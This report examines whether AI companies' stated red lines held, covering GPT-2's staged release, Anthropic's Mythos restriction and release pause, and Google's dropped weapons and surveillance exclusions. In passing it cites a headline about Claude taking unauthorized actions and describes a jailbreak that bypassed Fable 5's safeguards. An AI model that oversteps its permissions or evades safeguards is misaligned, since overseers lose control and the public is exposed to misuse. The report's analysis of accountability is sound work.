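# Red lines stated by AI companies and whether they held

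## What counts as a red line, and how to tell whether it held

A red line is an AI company's public statement that it will not do a specific thing, or will not do it until a specific condition is met. Since 2018, developers of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) have drawn red lines around weapons work, surveillance, the release of risky models, their own profits, and the training of systems they might be unable to make safe. For most of that period, few laws covered these areas, so the companies' promises were the main public rules.

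Five companies appear most often in disputes over these promises. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Google develops its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 it began letting outsiders download the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023.

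### Promises and their near relations

Suppose an invented company, Northgate, publishes the sentence "We will not sell our models to police forces for face recognition." This is a red line because it names an act, and anyone who later finds a contract for such a sale can show that Northgate crossed it.

Other sentences look similar but don't commit Northgate to anything. "We expect police forces to lose interest in face recognition" is a forecast, and nobody can break a forecast, even if it turns out false. "We believe people should be able to walk down a street unwatched" states a value, and Northgate could sell to the police the next day and argue that its contract respects that value. "We do not sell to police forces" describes current practice. This last kind causes the most trouble, because companies often write in the present tense and readers hear a promise about the future. Taken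 literally, the sentence was true when Northgate published it and stops being true when Northgate signs its first police contract. Whether Northgate has also broken its word depends on where it made the statement, since a page headed "Our commitments" invites readers to rely on it in a way that a reply to a journalist may not.

Goals are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for testing frontier models for catastrophic risks and for what it must do about the results. It describes the targets on Anthropic's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One target, from February 2026, was to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in Anthropic's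 bounty programme. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of meeting this goal, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded it as complete in October 2026. Missing it would not have crossed a red line. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' pledges on the site AI Lab Watch, had urged companies in *AI companies' commitments* (2024) to make this kind of distinction by separating explanations of their plans from binding commitments. Such labels make promises easier to recognise, but they also let a company relabel a promise as a goal when it no longer wants to be bound by it.

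Many red lines are conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. Some promises also contain an escape clause that lets the company set the promise aside. For instance, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its required safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change adds no meaningful risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

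Campaigners for international treaties use "red line" in another sense. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on uses and behaviours of AI. The campaign behind it wants governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. A company's promise is weaker because the company can usually withdraw it.

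### Where companies write their promises, and who can change them

How easily a promise can change depends largely on the document that contains it.

| Where the promise stands | What such a text contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Rules for what customers may do with a company's models | Management, by posting a new version |
| Principles page | General statements of what the company will and will not build | Management, by posting a new version |
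| Corporate charter | The company's legal purpose and structure | The board and usually the shareholders; at a nonprofit, state attorneys general may object |
| Safety framework | Tests for catastrophic risk, and what must follow from the results | Senior management or the board, depending on the company |
| Pledge to a government | Commitments that several companies make together | No signatory can reword it alone, but each can stop following it |
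| Executive's remark or essay | Anything | The speaker |

Titles can mislead. The text that OpenAI published in 2018 as its "Charter" is a principles page, and changing it takes no shareholder vote.

Safety frameworks vary most. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, the research group that first proposed such documents in 2023. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It also keeps the old versions online with the changes marked, which makes its edits unusually easy to follow. It has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

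An internal safety group at OpenAI reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI calls the framework "a living document", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. A separate text, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal compliance. OpenAI's lawyers manage updates to that text, and two boards or their committees see material changes "for oversight". The company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, so a change could be a month old before outsiders read it.

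Pledges to governments tend to include an end point. Signatories to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said they intended to keep to the list until regulation covered substantially the same issues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is less formal, setting out voluntary actions by Anthropic in an essay on Dario Amodei's personal website. Amodei is the company's chief executive, so readers can reasonably take him to speak for it, but an essay has no amendment procedure.

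### Five outcomes

A promise starts to bind when a certain event, its trigger, occurs, such as a test result, a customer's demand or a finished model. The promise is kept if the trigger occurs and the company does as it promised, and untested if the trigger has never occurred, however long the promise has stood. It is revised when the company rewords it and leaves the new wording in force, and dropped when the company removes it. It is breached when the company acts against it while it is still in force. One promise can go through several of these states in turn.

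Public debate often fails to distinguish between weakening a commitment, eliminating it and breaking it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or eliminated" earlier commitments to pause. A weakened commitment may still stop something, unlike an eliminated one, and neither word implies that a company broke a rule it had at the time.

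A promise is hard to judge when the company rewrites it just before it would have applied. Suppose a company called Northgate promises not to release any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill until an outside laboratory has checked the model's safeguards. A week before release, its new model scores 62 per cent. Two days later, Northgate changes the promise to let its own staff do the check. They do so, and Northgate releases the model on schedule.

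The outcome is "revised". Northgate did not breach the promise, because the wording in force on the day of release allowed the release. "Kept" would credit Northgate for obeying a rule it had just changed to permit the release, and "untested" is wrong because the score had already triggered the promise. If Northgate had deleted the sentence, the outcome would be "dropped". If it had released the model on Tuesday and edited the text on Wednesday, it would have breached the promise, and the later edit would not undo the breach. If Northgate had also promised 30 days' notice of any change, Wednesday's edit would have breached that second promise while revising the first.

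"Revised" is arguably too lenient a label for Northgate, since a promise is meant to bind when it becomes inconvenient. But the same label applies to a company that rewrites a rule a year ahead, with no such model in sight, which is much more innocent. Telling the two cases apart requires the date of the change, what the company knew on that date, and whether its later conduct would have broken the old rule.

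One real example of a late rewording came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard it had promised for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The old text explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic put the standard into effect for the first time later that month. It argued that the danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may well be right, but the change still counts as a late revision.

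### Four questions for every case

One test of a red line is how precisely it is worded. The OECD post suggests drawing one boundary around clearly acceptable conduct and another around clearly unacceptable conduct, then shrinking the grey area between them. This works for a ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission but not for a ban on "power-seeking", because almost any competent plan involves gaining some resources. Even so, the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller, writing about nuclear diplomacy, argue that every line a state might draw for another, such as a ban on enriching uranium or testing a bomb, has weaknesses that the other side can exploit. AI companies draw lines for themselves, and *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French centre CeSIA, argues that these are often weak or vague, which makes them easy to reinterpret for the next, more powerful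 model.

A red line can be hard to apply even when it is defined by a number. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew an average of 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a single year. Anthropic revised its definition of such a speed-up in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level for other reasons. Anthropic decided that this would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

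Whether a red line held is easier to judge when people outside the company can see what triggers it. If the trigger is a customer's demand, the customer can talk about it. A dangerous capability is much harder to observe. Karnofsky's example of a "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can test that directly, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions in biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder ability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. A model that looks weak may also do better with different prompts or tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, argues that setting thresholds in advance creates accountability. Thresholds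 do this only to the extent that outsiders can tell when a model has reached one, and often the only people with the evidence work for the company.

A kept promise shows a company's resolve only if keeping it meant giving up something the company wanted. How much a company gave up is hard to judge from outside, as an exchange in October 2026 showed. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei answered with a list of acts from the same year that he called commercially costly, among them strict filters on biology questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the acts came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act. Most of the acts also did not fulfil an earlier promise, so they are evidence of the company's character and only indirect evidence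 of whether it keeps its promises.

A red line is easier to assess if we know who outside the company could enforce it. A board does not count, even one with real powers, because it is part of the company. A reviewer who can only report does not count either. Anthropic, for example, commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but the reviewer cannot stop a release. Courts, regulators, attorneys general and customers with a contract can sometimes do more than report. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher objects that companies write their own rules and then judge their own performance, with no independent body to settle a dispute before a model ships.

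### What a set of cases can show

The cases in this report are hand-picked. Sampling would require a full list of promises, and they are scattered across web pages, legal filings and interviews. Stein-Perlman asked readers to point out anything missing from the list compiled for AI Lab Watch.

News reporting tilts the choice of cases towards broken red lines. The best measurements of this bias come from party politics. Müller's *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises* (2020) analysed more than 430,000 statements about political commitments in 22 newspapers from four countries, over 33 electoral cycles. The papers covered broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones, and two British tabloids 3.5 to 4 times as often, although earlier research had found that parties keep a large share of their pledges. These ratios can't be assumed to apply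 to AI companies, but a similar bias probably exists, since a company that quietly declines a contract gives a reporter little to write about. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a breach inside a laboratory may never become public either.

Compilations by campaign groups have their own bias. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* describes itself as a collection of inconsistent statements, shifting baselines and broken promises, so it leaves out promises that were kept. It also mixes kinds of statement. Of its four entries on Amodei, one starts from a forecast about AI's destructive potential, one from a statement that extinction risk deserves priority, and one from advice to governments. Only the fourth, that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art, resembles a red line. Companies select for promises they kept. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025)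 and the "Transparency Hub" where Anthropic describes how it is meeting its pledges are both companies' accounts of their own conduct. Calvin's list of complaints and the list of costly acts that Amodei set against it covered the same company over the same year but had no item in common.

A count of kept and broken promises drawn from such material would therefore be a poor measure of how often AI companies keep their word. Individual cases can still show how a company came to break a promise, or what led it to keep one.

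## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and what became of the practice

Staged release means making a model available in steps, so that its developer can watch for harm before taking the next one. OpenAI made the idea famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence with a page of plausible prose, though it often needed several tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

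OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, writing that "we are not releasing the trained model" because of concerns about malicious uses. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

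The February announcement contained no schedule for further releases. OpenAI committed only to discussing its strategy publicly again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update, when it released the second model.

### Four models in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Larger versions carried too much risk of misuse |
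| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners, and talks with groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more convincing than the previous model's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers, who supplied some of the evidence it used. OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the evidence in detail.

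Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how convincing readers found GPT-2's text. They fed the opening of a real New York Times article to each of the three larger versions, generated 20 continuations per version, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66 per cent of the time. The 774-million model and the full model scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real newspaper. In a follow-up, they stopped selecting samples by hand and had readers score the text for clarity, accuracy and believability. OpenAI reported combined scores, out of 10, of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

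The last increase in size therefore added only 0.19 points, against 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. The reasoning is sound but limited, because it compares each model only with the one OpenAI had just released. A developer that always argues this way can make many small increases that add up to a large one, without ever facing a decision that looks large.

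The work on detection was less encouraging. In May, OpenAI published a simple program for telling GPT-2's text from human writing. On text generated with no limits on word choice, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By November, OpenAI had a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

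The gap matters because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both machine and human posts. It catches 95 of the machine posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are human. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but still released the full model.

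A third line of evidence was that others could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so withholding it protected very little. OpenAI said it had still kept to its slower plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

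OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found talk of misusing GPT-2 there but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. Most people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching forums couldn't reveal what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

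OpenAI never specified in advance what result would stop the next release. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan. One of its partners, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, then showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI published this finding alongside the full model. It may have been right that the finding did not justify further delay, but without a threshold, outsiders could not tell how bad a finding would have had to be to justify one.

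### The objections of 2019

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for press coverage. Packt Hub collected similar complaints from Twitter. Machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" and accused it of hype, fear-mongering and obstructing science. AI researcher Mark Riedl thought the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented others from checking the results. Other researchers defended the decision as a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

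Later events partly support the complaint about publicity. Solaiman and colleagues themselves attributed the early talk of misuse on forums to media attention after the announcement, and that talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning thus seems to have advertised GPT-2 to some of the people it was worried about. But the critics were really attacking OpenAI's motive, and this isn't evidence about that.

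Defenders of the staged release answered the charge of closed science by arguing that somebody had to start weighing the harm a release might do. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, that people had never relied more on social media for the truth, and that research could progress sustainably only if developers considered misuse. The damage to science was also temporary, since anyone could download the full model and its code within nine months. OpenAI offered less than that for GPT-2's successors.

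OpenAI had anticipated the objection about replication. It wrote in February that it knew other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. That is roughly what happened. The delay lasted months, and in that time a few other developers adopted similar practices. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their own text generator, GROVER, in increments, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its models.

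### Why it was only a practice

Very little of this was a promise. In February, OpenAI quoted a line from its 2018 Charter forecasting that it "expect[ed]" safety concerns to reduce its publishing. In May, it expressed only a hope when it described staged release as a way to publish GPT-2 "and hopefully future releases". Its one clear commitment was to return to the subject after six months, which it did with its August release and report.

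Staged release was therefore a practice that OpenAI could end without breaching a commitment, amending a document, giving notice or owing anyone an explanation. Critics of its later releases could fairly say that it had abandoned a good habit, but not that it had broken its word, because it had never promised in writing to continue. The informality also had an advantage, since GROVER's developers could copy the method within months without negotiating an agreement.

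*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release. It suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who got early access, so that auditors who published unflattering results would not fear losing theirs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still found no standard length for the stages. It also described a failed attempt by Stability AI, which in 2022 offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

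### From GPT-3 to tests lasting days

With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI switched from releasing the weights in stages to keeping them and offering access through an interface, starting in June 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Customers had to join a waiting list until OpenAI dropped it in November 2021.

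OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface, which made the release reversible. It could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them, so at each stage it had to judge what anyone might later do with the model. With GPT-3, it could cut off an abusive customer or tighten the rules after launch. It could also charge for every use, and it gave both income and control over misuse as reasons for the change. OpenAI still released GPT-3 in stages, but it did so by opening the same model to more users instead of publishing larger and larger models, as it had with GPT-2.

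When a company can reverse a release, it has less need to find every danger beforehand, but some harms happen too fast for it to react. Much of the caution therefore moved to before launch. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after testing it for about six months.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing period. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to assess new models. Some had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. The sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

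OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and care. Critics also complained that testers sometimes examined an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI replied that the two versions were practically identical.

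Automation is a reasonable answer for existing tests, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. It is a weaker answer to the problem the GPT-4 tester described, because finding an unexpected ability takes people who try things, notice something odd and follow it up, and a few days leave little time for that. However, the reports rely on anonymous accounts and include no example of a danger that OpenAI missed because it hurried. OpenAI had also never set a minimum testing period in its staged-release statements, so a shorter one did not contradict them.

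### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made the clearest return to staged release in April 2026. Two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had co-written OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had discovered thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. According to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026), these included some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports its test results, that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities.

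Anthropic gave access to selected organisations instead. Its *Project Glasswing* lists as launch partners the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

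Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so that they could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could use it to find them. It expected that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2's full release in 2019 mainly to allow time for study and discussion, whereas Anthropic's partners had the specific task of fixing flaws. This makes Anthropic's restriction easier to justify and, in principle, easier to evaluate, because one can count the flaws the partners fixed.

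Anthropic chose the partners itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said the two companies were giving priority to businesses critical to the internet and to maintainers of widely used open-source code. That is a sensible rule for protecting the most people, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude models through their cloud services, and no neutral body of the kind proposed in 2021 checked the selection.

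As with GPT-2, no earlier promise required the company to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It also said that it did not plan to release the model generally, but wanted to offer models of that class widely once new safeguards were in place.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 was a configuration of a newer model with added protections, and Anthropic had said in April that it intended something like this. Stan (2026) was therefore not quite right to write, in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, that Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model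 and then "released that model anyway".

The stronger criticism is that the protections were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic considered the unguarded model too dangerous to publish, so a Fable 5 whose safeguards were easy to bypass could pose much the same danger. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June because of a jailbreak, and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service. They were back by 1 July with a new classifier, a program that screens for signs of misuse. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

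Anthropic had released the model with safeguards, as it said it would, but had never said how well they had to work. Their effectiveness is the central question in a release of this kind, because the public and the trusted partners use the same underlying model and only the safeguards make their access different.

The practice had spread again by September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

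### Anthropic's hold on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had gone further and "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The classifiers did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thought more capable models required. The pause had already delayed some launches.

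Press coverage confused the hold on releases with another measure in the same essay. Johnson's article treats six weeks as the length of the delay to the model's public release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes clear that six weeks is the minimum delay to training a future model. The hold on releases has no end date.

The pause appears to still be in force in early December. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates its latest frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, and Rojas found that they were still the newest on 1 December. Anthropic has not announced an end to the pause. Four days without a launch after the essay would be weak evidence alone, but combined with an explicit statement that the pause is in force, they are enough to presume that it continues.

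It is less certain when the hold began, because "recently" could mean before or after 9 November. If it began before then, Anthropic must have exempted Fable 5.2 or judged its classifiers good enough for that model. It seems more likely that the hold began after 9 November, in which case it was at most three weeks old when the public heard of it.

The cost of the hold to Anthropic is hard to estimate. Amodei called such delays costly, and postponing a launch postpones sales. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the essay. The rise does not show that investors thought the hold would cost Anthropic nothing, because the essay also covered training and regulation, and there were rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in codebreaking.

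Unlike OpenAI's statements about GPT-2, Amodei's sentence has the form of a red line, because it commits Anthropic not to generally release new frontier models until its classifiers improve. So far Anthropic has kept that commitment. But Amodei named no test that the classifiers must pass and no outsider who will check them, so Anthropic can end the hold whenever it decides that they are good enough. The wording also allows Anthropic to give new models to selected partners in the meantime. A published standard, such as the share of known jailbreaks that the classifiers must block, would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met its condition.

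## Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance

On 7 June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications that it promised not to pursue. The promise had no end date and stood for almost seven years.

The list grew out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Google applied machine learning to identify and classify objects in the images, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The military used the analysis in its process for choosing targets. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). About a week before it published its principles, Google announced that it would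 not renew the contract, *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported at the time.

### The four exclusions

In Pichai's post, Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of them are general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The red lines come at the end, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google said it would not design or deploy AI for:

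1. technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
2. weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
3. technologies that collect or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
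4. anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The first item is a cost-benefit test rather than a ban. The third depends on norms that Google did not identify. The second is the firmest, but for anything other than an obvious weapon, it depends on the technology's "principal purpose or implementation". It clearly rules out software that steers a missile and allows software that runs an army's payroll. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage is harder to classify. Its purpose is to label images, but if an officer uses the labels to decide what to bomb, it arguably facilitates injury directly. Maven, the project that led Google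 to write the text, involved roughly this kind of work, so the text did not clearly forbid it.

Google also reserved the right to change the promise. Its 2018 post mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach", and by 2024 the list of exclusions in Google's *AI Principles* ended with a warning that the list "may evolve".

### DeepMind's separate promises

Google had reportedly accepted a stricter condition four years earlier, when it bought DeepMind, then an independent laboratory in London. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google explicitly promised in 2014 to keep DeepMind's AI out of all military and weapons work.

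The text of this condition is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a term of the sale or a spoken assurance, how long it was meant to last, or whether it covered systems that DeepMind would build later with Google's money. The last point matters most because Google DeepMind now develops Gemini, which the Pentagon uses. If the condition covered Gemini, Google has breached it, unless the two sides had already dropped it privately.

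In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge from the Future of Life Institute to "neither participate in nor support" making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without human control. DeepMind's co-founders signed as individuals, including Demis Hassabis, who still runs the laboratory. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed.

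### Seven years with the promise in force

Google decided to let the Maven contract lapse before it made the promise, so the lapse does not count as keeping it. A better test came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google cited both its principles and its lack of government certifications for parts of the work. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the principles. The outcome is "kept", though Google gave up only a chance of winning, and perhaps a small one.

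Google then rebuilt its defence business by selling cloud services. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

The Nimbus contract caused the longest argument over whether Google was breaking its promise. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract provides Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Google has maintained that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

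Google's argument is more convincing on the words "principal purpose", because a general cloud service is not designed to injure anyone, whoever buys it. The critics have a stronger case on "implementation", which plausibly covers what a customer does with the technology. To prove a breach on that ground, they would have to show that the Israeli military used a particular Google service to facilitate injury directly, or for surveillance outside accepted norms. Showing that Google supplied an army and its arms makers is not enough, so the breach remains unproven. The customer holds most of the evidence that could settle this.

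### The removal of 4 February 2025

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles in the post *Responsible AI*, which also covered the company's annual report on the subject and its safety framework. Three "core tenets" replaced the old text: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

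Google kept two of the four exclusions in a weaker form. It still commits to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assessing whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It removed the bans on weapons and surveillance without replacing them. Hassabis and Manyika mentioned neither ban. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles, so a reader who did not know the old list would not have learned that Google had removed anything.

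They gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

The first reason has some merit, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers cannot easily know what each of them does with it. That supports narrowing the promise about deployment, but Google also deleted its promise not to design weapons, which it could have kept without monitoring any customer. The second reason supports helping democratic governments. As Turner objects, Google could accept all of it and still supply the military under a contract that excludes particular uses.

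Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had not consulted its employees or the public. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had left Google in 2023, criticised the change too.

The promise's outcome is "dropped", though Google has been reluctant to describe it that way. Turner quotes Hassabis as insisting in 2026 that "nothing's changed about our principles", and replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against risks, as it did in 2018, but Turner argues that a promise to decide case by case is not a principle, because nobody can violate it.

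### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025, five months after the removal, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to Google, according to the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The notice describes prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains".

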